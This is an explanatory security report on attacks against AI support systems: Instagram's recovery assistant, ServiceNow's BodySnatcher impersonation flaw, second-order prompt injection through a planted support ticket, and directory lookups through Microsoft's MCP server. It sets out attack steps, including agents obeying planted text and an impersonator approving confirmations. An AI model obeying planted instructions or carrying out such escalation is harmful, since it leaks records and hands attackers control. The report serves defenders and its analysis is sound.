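Meta stated in its letters that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the Telegram video also said their method failed against every account that had it. Krebs on Security concluded that even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. Meta would want the flaw to look small, while people selling stolen accounts would want their method to look powerful, so their agreement is good evidence that the method failed against accounts with two-factor authentication.

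Several early reports claimed that the flaw let attackers get past two-factor authentication. Quartz (2026) wrote that they bypassed it by changing the email address on the account, and Tangermann wrote that the new address allowed them to complete it. Both may have mistaken the emailed code for a second factor. That code was part of the recovery procedure and served in place of the old password. If the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, the attacker would still have needed another code from the owner's phone or an app.

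The strongest contrary evidence comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that she said someone had taken over her second account, which had a four-letter username, even though two-factor authentication was on. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got in. The attacker may have used another method, or two-factor authentication may have failed in some cases.

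Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so its total of 20,225 would leave out any account where an attacker had got past that protection.

Two-factor authentication also does not prevent the reset itself. An owner who had it could still find that the old password no longer worked, as Wong reported happened with her main account. She told Reuters that it took her five to ten minutes to get back in.

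### Attacks after the announced fix

On Monday 1 June, Stone said that Meta had fixed the problem. The next day, according to The Next Web, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram groups claimed that the method still worked. Pixel Envy's *The Meta A.I.-Powered Instagram Account Takeover Problem Gets Worse* quotes TechCrunch, a technology news site, as also saying that the campaign seemed to have continued.

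Some of the hackers claimed that Meta had only removed a "Get Support" button from the app and left the service behind it running, so anyone who could write a script could still reach the assistant. Companies sometimes make this mistake because hiding a button is quick, but it doesn't stop attackers who send requests directly to the server. However, the hackers making the claim were selling stolen accounts and had reason to advertise a working method.

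Meta contradicts them in its letters, saying that on the day it identified the attacks it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from its live systems and cancelled every reset link that the path had produced. If the links had stayed valid, an attacker with an unused one could have opened it even after the repair.

Reports of lost access from those days are also hard to interpret because Meta was itself locking people out. It put every account that might have been affected behind a mandatory security check and told the owners to reset their passwords. Stone warned that some people would receive reset notices or have to answer security questions. An owner who could not log in on 2 June might have been a new victim, an earlier victim who had only just noticed, or someone locked out by Meta's security measures. This doesn't explain Wong's second account, so the question remains open.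 There is little evidence of a widespread attack after 1 June, and Maine's listing doesn't give an end date.

### Repair and aftermath

Meta promised the attorneys general that, before relaunching the tool, it would fix the email check so that the system compares the address with the account's existing information before starting any reset. It also promised to review similar recovery procedures on its other services. That review may matter more than the fix, because any other route to a reset could lack the same check.

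According to the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to leave all products running and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". This is probably the tool called High Touch Support in the letters, although neither source connects the two. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported that Meta had disabled "the AI chatbot", which could suggest that the whole support assistant was gone. Judging by the documents, Meta closed only the route for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

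Pausing only the experiment was reasonable if Meta's diagnosis is right, because a missing email check in one procedure doesn't justify switching off a chatbot that answers questions about notification settings. But if Schneier is right, Meta stopped the experiment in which the weakness had become public and left the same kind of model connected to other account tools.

According to Maine's listing, Meta notified the affected users electronically on 19 June, 19 days after it discovered the attacks, and did not offer them identity-theft protection. Meta had already sent some owners security warnings in the first days of June. Under NIST's rule, the account holder must be notified of every recovery. A message to the old address at each reset could have alerted thousands of owners during the attack, and might have alerted Meta well before 31 May.

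The Daily Hodl (2026) reported in June that several law firms had announced they were looking into class actions. Law firms often make such announcements to find clients, and no lawsuit or regulatory action against Meta over the incident appears to have become public as of early December 2026.

Meta has meanwhile expanded its use of AI in support. In August it made an AI assistant the main source of help for outside programmers who build on its services (Lieberman, 2026, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*). The assistant's topics include setting up accounts and configuring permissions, but the announcement presents it mainly as a way to get answers without searching documentation or filing support tickets. Meta does not seem to have announced a relaunch of the Instagram recovery tool. In September the product page for the support assistant still listed login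 help for locked-out users in select US and Canadian cases, and password resets as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram".

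## ServiceNow's chat interface: impersonation with an email address

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to keep their support tickets, equipment lists, user accounts and other business records. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, use it. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, head of research at the security company AppOmni, told ServiceNow about a flaw in its chat interface. An outsider with no login could act as any user whose email address they knew, and could then get an AI agent to create a new administrator account. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher, and its official number is CVE-2025-12420. The technical details below come from his explanation in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

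### How ServiceNow recognises a chat user

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's older chatbot. It works out what a message is about and starts a matching "topic", a fixed procedure for a task such as filing a ticket or resetting a password. It can do only what a developer has written into a topic. Employees often use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, which pass their messages to ServiceNow through an interface for outside programs.

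ServiceNow has to identify both the program that delivers a message and the person who wrote it. The program presents a credential, and each customer normally creates its own, as described in ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication*. To identify the person, an administrator can turn on automatic linking. Virtual Agent then looks for a ServiceNow user with the messaging account's email address, as ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* explains. If it finds a match, it treats the person as "linked (authenticated)" and doesn't ask for a login. The rest of the conversation runs with that user's permissions. People without a link must log in or continue as guests, who can find only public topics, according to ServiceNow's help page.

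This arrangement can be reasonably safe even though an email address is not proof of identity. An employee on Teams has already logged in to Microsoft, and the messaging service supplies the address, so the employee never types it. ServiceNow's sample script reads the address from another service's reply, in a field named after Microsoft's term for a user's login. The match is therefore as reliable as the program that supplies the address, provided no one else can pose as that program.

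### One secret and an unchecked address

ServiceNow later extended the chat interface so that outside AI agents could communicate with agents inside ServiceNow. Its Now Assist AI Agents application added new connections for them, which used the same fixed secret in every customer's installation. Anyone who learned the secret could contact any installation where the connections were active. The secret alone was of little use, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as an unknown outsider.

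However, the new connections also used automatic linking and required only a matching email address. Slack or Teams would have verified the sender's identity, but here the sender could put an administrator's address in the message, and ServiceNow would process the conversation as the administrator's. Two-factor authentication and single sign-on did not prevent this, because the attacker did not have to go through the login that enforced them.

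A ServiceNow attacker would supply the victim's email address and immediately have the victim's permissions in the chat. The Instagram attackers instead supplied their own address to receive a password reset.

### Why the flaw was minor without an agent

Costello considered the shared secret and the email linking a "relatively minimal" risk on their own. ServiceNow sent its replies to a preset web address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker could send messages as anyone but never see the replies. The most useful attack he found was to have the chatbot pass a message to a human support worker, if the organisation offered that service. The message would appear to come from an administrator and might ask for an account for a new contractor.

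This may be a bigger risk than Costello suggests. The caller in the Clorox case allegedly succeeded without any proof of identity, and here the request would arrive under a trusted colleague's identity. But if a support worker asked a question, the attacker could not read it and so could not give a sensible reply. The attack also depended on a person agreeing to help.

An AI agent can plan and carry out several steps from one message, so an attacker who could reach an agent no longer needed to read replies or persuade a support worker.

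### The hidden route to the agents

ServiceNow had built a separate interface where outside agents had to log in with a ServiceNow account. Costello read its code and found that, after checking the login, it rewrote each request in the chat interface's format and put it in the same queue as chat messages. An attacker could skip the login by sending a message in that format directly to the chat interface, where the shared secret was enough.

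The message had to name an internal topic that starts agents. ServiceNow blocked customers from opening this topic in its design tool and hid some of the related code. Costello showed that an administrator of any installation could still print the hidden values. An attacker with access to one installation could therefore learn the message format and use it against others.

An agent could run outside testing if it was switched on and the user had permission to run it, even if no one had made it available in a suitable chat channel. Customers generally believed that the channel was required too. ServiceNow checked the permission of the administrator being impersonated, so the attacker passed. A customer could therefore be exposed through an agent that it had never offered to its employees.

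### From a chat message to an administrator account

Costello's demonstration used the Record management AI agent, an example that ServiceNow supplied with its AI product. Estéfano, a ServiceNow employee, had introduced this agent in an August 2025 tutorial, where it fetched, created and updated records as part of a workflow for resolving support tickets. ServiceNow stores tickets, user accounts and the assignment of roles to users as records in tables, and the agent's tool could create a record in any table. An agent supplied for work on tickets could therefore also create users and make them administrators, which made it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

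Costello, posing as an administrator, instructed the agent to create a user with an email address he controlled and to give that user the administrator role. To assign the role, the agent needed the new user's internal identifier, which Costello could not see because the replies went elsewhere. He therefore put both tasks in the same message, so that the agent could take the identifier from the first task and use it in the second. The secret, the message format, and the identifiers of the example agent and the administrator role were the same in every installation, so the only thing an attacker needed to find for a particular installation was an administrator's email address.

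The language model helped most by combining the tasks. The agent worked out the sequence from the instruction, so no developer had to write a topic for it in advance.

Costello did not know the new account's password, so he set one through the ordinary forgotten-password procedure and logged in with full administrator rights. Sending reset links only to the address on file would not have stopped him, because that address was his own. Permission to create or edit user records can therefore be as dangerous as permission to reset passwords, even if it isn't treated as part of account recovery.

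Costello warns that allowing only single sign-on logins would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because an attacker could have told the agent to turn on password logins first or to create a way into the data that required no login. He does not demonstrate these variations, but they are plausible for an agent that can write to any table.

Willing (2026) observes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that the attack did not need clever prompt injection. The agent received direct instructions from someone ServiceNow had identified as an administrator, whereas AppOmni's earlier demonstration with support tickets relied on planted text.

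### Why asking for confirmation did not help

The agent's record-creating tool ran in "supervised" mode, which ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* defines as requiring a person's input while the tool runs. The agent asked for confirmation before creating the user and again before assigning the role.

Both times the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was Costello, the impersonator. He could not see the questions, but he knew when to expect them. He waited eight to ten seconds, sent a short message telling the agent to continue, and later sent the same message to approve the administrator role.

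ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* recommends supervised mode for sensitive actions, mainly to protect against an agent that does something unexpected. This can work well, because an employee who asked for a ticket update can refuse if the agent proposes to create an administrator account instead. In Costello's attack, the agent proposed what the requester wanted. The approval confirmed that the requester still wanted the action but gave no evidence that the requester was the administrator.

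To stop an impersonator, the software has to send the question somewhere the impersonator cannot answer it, such as the real administrator's phone or a second administrator. Either would also have alerted someone to the attack. In this case, the software might also have stopped the attack within the chat by putting a random code in each question and requiring it in the reply before continuing. That would have blocked an attacker who could not read the questions, but not one who could, so it would be a poor substitute for a separate channel.

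### Severity and disclosure

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers. MITRE (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, published the official record on 12 January 2026, and AppOmni's technical account followed that week. The Stack reported that ServiceNow had kept its first advisory behind a customer portal. ServiceNow told Costello that it had waited so that customers who run the software on their own servers had time to upgrade. This is a good reason to delay, since publishing the method earlier would have helped attackers more than it helped those customers.

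ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The score reflects that the attack works over a network and requires neither a login nor any action by the victim. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, listed no separate assessment by NIST.

ServiceNow classified the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the example agent well but covers only part of the problem. The impersonation was an authentication failure, and it would have been possible even if every agent had been harmless.

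ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The ServiceNow statement Willing quotes doesn't explain how the company looked for attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 January. But an attack might have been hard to notice. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user. He suggested checking whether the connection came from the administrator's usual network address, and looking for new accounts with email addresses outside the company.

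### What ServiceNow repaired

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's immediate fixes were to replace the connections' credentials and remove the example agent from customers' installations. Customers with their own servers had to upgrade the affected applications themselves.

AppOmni says cloud customers don't need to do anything, but the ServiceNow advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* covers only "the majority of hosted instances". MITRE's record mentions separate updates for hosted customers with unique configurations, who would be wise to check their version numbers.

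ServiceNow's documentation from August 2026 again lists an agent with the same name and a tool for creating records. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* now specifies which roles the agent may use to access data, and by default outside agents cannot call it. This may be a restricted successor to the agent that ServiceNow removed, though the documentation doesn't connect the two.

In December 2025 ServiceNow also introduced a required setting called role masking, which Chen, another ServiceNow employee, announced. It applies to agents that act with their user's permissions, which is the default. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent receives only the listed roles that the user also holds. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that the limit applies even when a highly privileged user calls the agent. With a suitable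 list, the example agent probably could not have created an administrator account, even at a real administrator's request. Chen does not present the setting as a response to BodySnatcher, but it could limit the damage from a similar attack even if the impersonation succeeded.

### What customers must still decide

An email address remains an unsafe form of login even after a stolen or shared secret is replaced. Costello's most important recommendation is to require a second factor whenever ServiceNow links an outside chat user to an account, which would have stopped his attack at the impersonation stage. The setting is easy to get wrong because customers must both choose the stricter option in the menu and make sure the script that links the accounts carries out the check. A second factor is also less convenient, since automatic linking exists to spare employees another login.

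Role masking also depends on the customer. Administrators with the right access can override it by allowing an agent all roles, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, masking does not apply to agents that run under their own identity, which receive every role assigned to that identity. A customer could therefore formally meet the requirement and still have an agent that can create administrators.

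AppOmni also advises customers to review new agents before deploying them and to switch off any left unused for 90 days. Switching off idle agents makes particular sense here because the hidden route could start any active agent. Reviewing their own agents would have helped customers less, since ServiceNow had supplied the dangerous one. Costello told The Stack that customers mostly have to rely on ServiceNow to fix problems in its products. But customers are responsible for their own agents and connections, and they could recreate the flaw by combining email linking with a similarly powerful agent.

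### Whether it was the most severe AI vulnerability

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The company sells security products for ServiceNow, and its article on the flaw promotes one of them, AgentGuard, along with a training workshop. ThaiCERT and TechRadar repeated the claim and attributed it to researchers, but neither compared the flaw with other vulnerabilities itself.

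The flaw was serious. An outsider could gain full control of a system that holds some of a large company's most sensitive records, and the same method would work against many companies. ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 supports this, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The superlative is much harder to defend. AppOmni doesn't compare BodySnatcher with other flaws, and BodySnatcher has no known victims, unlike the Instagram flaw. ServiceNow has since fixed another flaw, described by Rapid7, that could in certain circumstances let an outsider with no login run code on its platform. That flaw could be just as damaging, and the published description doesn't mention an agent.

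Some figures also make the exposure look wider than it was. ThaiCERT's 85% covers companies that use ServiceNow for any purpose, but the example agent came only with the AI product. Costello's remark to TechInformed that "all customers were at risk" therefore seems too broad. According to *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026), he also said that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications, but the company does not say how many Fortune 100 customers it has.

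The attack began with a shared password and an unchecked email address, so "AI-driven" is also a loose description of it. Costello makes a more modest claim in the same article, that agents greatly increase the damage from traditional security flaws. His demonstration supports this well, because an attacker using the same impersonation could create an administrator account through an agent, but could otherwise do no more than send a misleading message to a support worker.

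## ServiceNow's support tickets: instructions planted in text an agent reads

Two months before Costello published BodySnatcher, he described an attack on ServiceNow's agents in which everyone used their own account. A user with very few permissions wrote instructions in a support ticket, and an administrator later asked an agent to process it. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the planted text sits in a record until someone has an agent read it.

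### The two tickets

For his test, Costello put several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only the administrator could use. One categorised support tickets by reading their fields and summarising them. Another, a Record management agent like the one in the BodySnatcher demonstration, could read, create and update tickets and other task records.

He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. ServiceNow's access rules prevented this user from opening a confidential ticket. Logged in as this user, Costello filed a new ticket with a description addressed to any agent that might read it. He wrote that before finishing its normal job, the agent had to copy the confidential ticket's description into the new ticket. He added that if the agent could not do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

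The administrator then asked for help with the new ticket, and the agents did as the text instructed.

| Step | Whose instruction | Whose permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the new ticket | Attacker's | Attacker's |
| The categorising agent reads the new ticket | Administrator's | Administrator's |
| The categorising agent enlists the records agent | Attacker's | Administrator's |
| The records agent reads the confidential ticket | Attacker's | Administrator's |
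| The records agent copies its text into the new ticket | Attacker's | Administrator's |
| The attacker opens the new ticket | Attacker's | Attacker's |

Every permission check worked correctly. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket, and the attacker was allowed to read a ticket they had filed. The access rules checked who was opening a record but not where its text had come from, so the confidential text lost its protection as soon as the agent copied it into the attacker's ticket.

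Unlike Hardy's compiler, which had permissions from two sources, ServiceNow's agents had only the administrator's permissions, but they took instructions from two people.

### How one agent enlists another

ServiceNow's agents can pass work to each other even if no developer has put them in the same workflow. A component called the orchestrator looks for the agent best suited to a task, and another component manages the handover. AppOmni reports that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist. Chen explains in *AI Agent tools* that the orchestrator considers a tool's name and description when deciding whether to use it. So an attacker probably doesn't need to know which agents a company has, because describing the work may be enough for the orchestrator to find a suitable one.

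The orchestrator could find the records agent because three conditions held by default. The language model has to support such discovery, and both models that customers could choose for chat at the time did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant on one team. The agents also have to be "discoverable", and ServiceNow makes them discoverable when the customer publishes them.

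An administrator could easily misunderstand that last setting. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* (2025), updated six months before the disclosure, explains that a discoverable agent starts when it matches something a user types. The explanation doesn't mention requests from other agents.

### Why the administrator's permissions applied

By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever calls them. That limits what the caller can do, but it makes planted text most dangerous when an administrator has an agent read it.

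The permissions also carry over from one agent to the next. According to ServiceNow, each component passes on the identity it runs under, and the platform checks that identity against the next component's access rules. A rule that only administrators may call the records agent would not have blocked the call, because it came with an administrator's identity.

In Costello's test, nothing happened until the administrator made a request. Developers can also set agents to start automatically, such as when an email arrives or someone creates a ticket. In an example from ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, a workflow starts when someone files a high-priority ticket, and it runs as the employee assigned to that ticket. The agent could then follow planted instructions with that employee's permissions before anyone had read them. According to the guide, developers can also have the workflow run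 as a person named in another field of the ticket. If they chose the person who filed it, the agent would have only the attacker's permissions and could not read the confidential ticket.

### Variants and the strength of the evidence

Costello used more complex text to get an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. This is the most serious result, because the attacker could then do almost anything without an agent's help. AppOmni doesn't identify the agent that assigned the role. It describes the records agent as working only on tables of tasks, which would not normally include role assignments. Either another agent assigned the role or the records agent could write to more tables than AppOmni describes. The second explanation is plausible because the agent in the BodySnatcher demonstration could create records in any table.

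Costello also had an agent email the contents of records to an outside address, in an installation that could send email. The attacker would not have to return to the ticket to collect the data, so this variant might work even for someone who can submit a ticket but has no login.

AppOmni doesn't report how many attempts Costello made or how often any version succeeded, so the test shows the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Costello also chose the agents, the channel and the settings. AppOmni reports no attack of this kind on a real company.

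AppOmni says the attack succeeds only if the tools can act without anyone's approval, but doesn't say whether ServiceNow supplied the tools that way or Costello changed them. In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the tool for creating records required confirmation, but copying a ticket takes tools for reading and updating, which may have had different settings. The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit "default configurations". There is good evidence that the way agents found each other was a default, but not that the lack of approval was.

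ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout the test. It uses a language model trained to recognise techniques such as role playing, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) warns that the protection may miss some attempts. Costello's text would have been hard to recognise as an attack because it mostly looked like an odd office procedure. A support worker might have a good reason to ask for details to be copied from one ticket into another.

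It is also possible that the protection detected the attack but didn't block it. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025) describes a product that logged suspected attacks and could also block them if customers chose that setting. AppOmni doesn't specify which setting Costello used or whether his attempts appeared in the log. The test therefore shows that having the protection on was not enough, but it provides little evidence of how well the detector works when set to block.

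### Whether an unsafe default is a flaw

When Costello reported his findings, ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello partly agreed, but he found the behavior alarming because it was, as he told The Hacker News, "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

ServiceNow has a reasonable case, because customers may want agents that can help each other with a task, and they can change the settings that allow it. It also can't patch the underlying weakness in language models, although designers can limit what planted text can make an agent do.

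But ServiceNow chose the defaults, under which a customer who put two of its ready-made agents in the same assistant would connect an agent that reads strangers' text to one that edits records, perhaps without realising it. Documentation is of little help to administrators who don't know about the setting. *Select channels and status for an AI agent* (2025), the instructions for choosing which assistants may call an agent, has no warning about planted text, though ServiceNow updated it on 23 November, the month of the disclosure.

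The classification matters to customers because a company that acknowledges a vulnerability will usually fix it, as ServiceNow did for BodySnatcher. If the company considers the behaviour intended, customers can install every update and still be exposed. They may also be blamed for the exposure. TechTarget wrote that the agents were vulnerable "when configured incorrectly", but the grouping and discoverability were ServiceNow's defaults. AppOmni also uses the word "misconfigurations", and it had a commercial interest, since it launched its monitoring product, AgentGuard, on 19 November 2025.

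The automatic grouping is a design flaw even though the software worked as intended. ServiceNow could have kept the feature and asked administrators to choose which agents may call each other. This would have taken administrators a little more time, but they would have known that the agents were connected.

### The recommended settings and what they cost

AppOmni mainly recommends requiring approval for powerful tools, including any that send email or read, create, change or delete records. This should work better here than it did against BodySnatcher, because the approval request would go to the real administrator, who might question why categorising one ticket involved copying another into it.

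Approval slows the work down, and people who must approve dozens of routine actions may stop reading the requests. Approving lookups would be especially tedious, and the sample agent in ServiceNow's guide looks up tickets without asking. A customer could probably get most of the benefit by requiring approval only for tools that change records or send messages. Costello's attacker gained nothing from the agent reading the confidential ticket until it copied the text somewhere the attacker could see it.

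AppOmni also advises customers to keep one setting turned off. When on, it makes tools run without approval even if an administrator has marked them as supervised. ServiceNow (2025) lists it as off by default. Leaving it off has no drawback unless a customer wants workflows with supervised tools to run unattended.

Another recommendation is to divide agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for a task. If the categorising agent and the records agent had been in separate teams, the first could not have enlisted the second. However, administrators would have to plan which agents work together, and employees might have to use several assistants. AppOmni acknowledges that attackers could still use planted text to misuse any agent left in the team. Administrators could also make the records agent undiscoverable, but by ServiceNow's definition, employees could then no longer start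 it by typing what they want.

Finally, AppOmni recommends monitoring what agents do and comparing the tools they use with the original task. A request to categorise one ticket should not normally involve reading another and copying its contents. Customers could make this comparison without buying AgentGuard, because ServiceNow records the tools used in each run and keeps those records for 13 months. But reviewing them would take staff time and might reveal a theft only after it had happened.

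### Changes to the defaults in 2026

ServiceNow has tightened some defaults since the disclosure, but it doesn't appear to have changed the ones that let agents find each other. Its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026) don't mention a change to automatic grouping or discoverability. Neither do the entries on agents in its *Highlights for all Brazil features and products* (2026), which cover the newest release and date from November.

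Role masking, required since December 2025, could stop planted text from making an agent assign the administrator role. It would do less to prevent the copying, because an agent that works on tickets may need a role that lets it read one ticket and edit another.

New installations also deny access to any agent until an administrator specifies who may call it. Customers who upgrade an older installation have to opt in. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) stresses that these rules determine who can call an agent, not what it can do afterwards. They would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to call the agents and nobody else could use the channel.

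In 2026, ServiceNow added a "kill switch" for agents that start repeatedly on the same record. It is meant to prevent runaway usage, and by default it responds only when at least 25 records show the problem, so one planted ticket would not trigger it. Customers can also now remove tools from ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which is more useful against planted instructions because it should let them keep a records agent for lookups while removing its ability to edit.

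ServiceNow's documentation is inconsistent on whether its prompt-injection protection now blocks attacks by default. One version of *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026) gives "block and log" as the default, except for custom skills and those in the "Platform" category. Another version, also dated 12 March, gives logging as the default and blocking as an option. ServiceNow advises customers to review the logs for a while before turning on blocking. Administrators would have to check the setting in their own installation.

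ServiceNow has also moved its agents to newer language models. GPT-5.4 has replaced GPT-5.2 as the default among models from outside suppliers. A newer model might refuse Costello's planted instructions more often, but repeating the test could not measure the improvement without a success rate from the original.

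## Directory lookups in plain language: Microsoft's Entra server and Copilot Studio agents

In Costello's tests, ServiceNow's agents did the most harm when they could create or change records. A read-only agent cannot make anyone an administrator, but it can help an attacker who has taken over one employee's account choose the next, because the company directory holds most of the information needed to decide. Microsoft's read-only server for querying a directory in plain language sets sensible limits on agents. However, an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can undo one of the most important limits.

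### What a directory tells an intruder

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry *Account Discovery* (2017) explains that a list of valid accounts helps attackers guess passwords, write targeted phishing messages and take accounts over. *Permission Groups Discovery* (2017) covers the next step, finding out who belongs to which group and who has elevated permissions. According to MITRE, companies can't easily prevent this second search because it uses ordinary system features.

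Names and email addresses can be enough for some attacks. BodySnatcher, for example, required only an administrator's email address. Group membership also shows what each person works on and can probably open, so an intruder looking for salary data would start with the payroll group. Role assignments identify the administrators.

An attacker who can look up administrators' login methods can see which administrator is the easiest target. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack on a large company by a ransomware gang it calls Storm-0501. The company's subsidiaries had separate directories in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. In one directory, the gang tried to log in as several privileged users, apparently with valid passwords, but second-factor and other login rules stopped it. It then mapped another subsidiary's directory and found an account with Entra's most powerful role, Global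 Administrator. The account belonged to no person and had no second factor registered. The gang reset the account's password and logged in. Because no second factor existed, the login page let the gang register its own.

The gang still could not open the company's cloud management site, which accepted logins only from computers registered in both the office network and the cloud. The gang tried one machine after another until it reached a server that qualified. A device list showing which machines were registered in both could have made this search unnecessary.

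Applications have accounts too, often with broad permissions, and a directory records who owns each application. According to Microsoft's documentation, the owner of an application in Entra can change its credentials by default. The owner of an application with broad permissions may therefore be as useful to an intruder as an administrator, and may be less well protected.

According to Microsoft (2026), intruders in a more recent attack started self-service password resets for selected employees and probably posed as IT support to persuade them to approve the login prompts. With the first stolen account, they ran a script that searched the directory for users by name pattern and role. They also tried to add a credential to an application's account but lacked the permission. The credential would have kept them inside even if the company locked the stolen user accounts. They went on listing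 applications and took over three more employees' accounts with the same reset method. Microsoft infers that the searches were meant to find privileged accounts, but it doesn't establish that the searches led them to those three accounts.

The intruders carried out both attacks without an AI agent, using a script in one and AzureHound, a tool that maps permissions in Microsoft's cloud, in the other. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists other groups that have used AzureHound, including one backed by Iran. But attackers have begun to use agents for this work. MITRE records a campaign in which they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search the user tables of internal databases for high-privilege accounts.

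Much of this information is already open to every employee, because Microsoft by default lets any ordinary member of an organisation list all its users, groups, applications and devices, and see who holds each administrator role. An administrator can stop ordinary employees from reading other people's records, but Microsoft advises against it except in special circumstances, partly because it may interfere with Teams. Another setting hides the administration website from ordinary employees, but Microsoft warns that it is not a security measure, since other programs can still query the same data.

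When an agent answers with an ordinary employee's permissions, an attacker who has stolen that employee's account therefore learns little more from the agent than from a script. The agent mainly saves the attacker from writing the script. The danger is greater when an agent answers people who have no account, or uses an administrator's permissions to answer ordinary employees.

### How a question becomes a directory query

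The Microsoft MCP Server for Enterprise connects AI agents to Entra through the Model Context Protocol. It has three tools, which Microsoft illustrates with an administrator asking how many users the organisation has.

The model first calls a search tool, which compares the question with a catalogue of example queries for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change data in Microsoft's cloud. The model picks the example that fits best, here a count of all users, fills in any details, and calls a second tool to run the query. The server checks the query against the permissions of the person who signed in and passes it to Graph. The model turns the result into a sentence such as "There are 10,930 users in the directory." The third tool lists the fields in each type of record, which helps the model write a valid query.

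The query tool accepts any read-only Graph query that the permissions allow. Microsoft's sample questions cover almost everything an intruder would want to know: all Global Administrators, the members of a group, the login methods each user has registered, the owner of an application, the devices of a named person and the accounts that nobody has used for 30 days. Administrators have good reasons to ask all of these questions, for example to find administrators without a second factor before a gang like Storm-0501 does.

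Office 365 for IT Pros' *Testing the MCP Server for Enterprise* found that the preview handled simple questions well. It correctly counted the organisation's security groups and the SharePoint sites connected to Teams, but it produced a script that did not work when asked which users were not making full use of an expensive licence. The reviewer concluded that the server was not ready for serious work, but this offers defenders little reassurance because a request for a list of administrators is a simple question.

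### What the server's limits prevent

The server cannot create accounts, change group membership, approve requests or reset passwords. This limit is in the software that runs the query, so it holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. An agent with access only to this server could not have created Costello's administrator account.

The server also has no directory access of its own. Microsoft supports only delegated permissions, so a user has to sign in, and the server returns only what that user is allowed to read. An employee therefore cannot use the server to get around their own restrictions the way Tymshare's customer used the compiler.

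An administrator can also limit the program through which the person asks by granting it only certain scopes, each of which covers one type of data, such as devices or role assignments. Microsoft lists 34 scopes. A help desk that only needs to look up users and groups could do without those for login methods and security policies. However, Microsoft's standard setup command grants every scope to Visual Studio Code, its program for writing software. If an organisation follows these instructions, scopes won't limit requests made through Visual Studio Code unless someone later removes the ones it doesn't need.

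The server's queries are also recorded if the organisation has turned on activity logs for Graph. Microsoft supplies a sample search that finds them and shows the time, the user, the query and whether it succeeded. The results don't include the question the user typed, so an investigator could learn that a query for all administrators ran under someone's name, but would need the agent's own chat records to find out whether that person had asked for it or planted text had triggered it.

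Microsoft launched the server as a public preview, which means it may change substantially. It was still in preview in August 2026, according to *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The server costs nothing extra and runs only in Microsoft's standard public cloud.

### When the signed-in user is an administrator

Microsoft promotes the server for IT help desks and administrative reports, so the person who signs in will often be an administrator. Some of the data, such as the records of automatic account creation, is available only to people with a suitable role. The agent can read only what its user can read, but this rule excludes very little when the user is an administrator.

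As in the ServiceNow support ticket example, planted text could make an agent use an administrator's permissions to query the directory for a stranger. If the agent has no other tools, though, the results appear only on the administrator's screen. The attacker can receive them only if the agent also has a tool that can send an email, edit a ticket or request a web page. Administrators should therefore query the directory through an agent that neither reads outsiders' messages nor sends any. Signing in with a role that can only read reports would also help, when that is enough for the task.

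An administrator can connect the server to an agent built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's instructions are to create the connection while signed in with an administrator account, then test it by asking how many users there are. The instructions cover what to do if the signed-in user has too few permissions to get an answer, but not what happens when colleagues with fewer permissions use the finished agent. That depends on whose credentials the tool uses.

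### Agents that run as their maker

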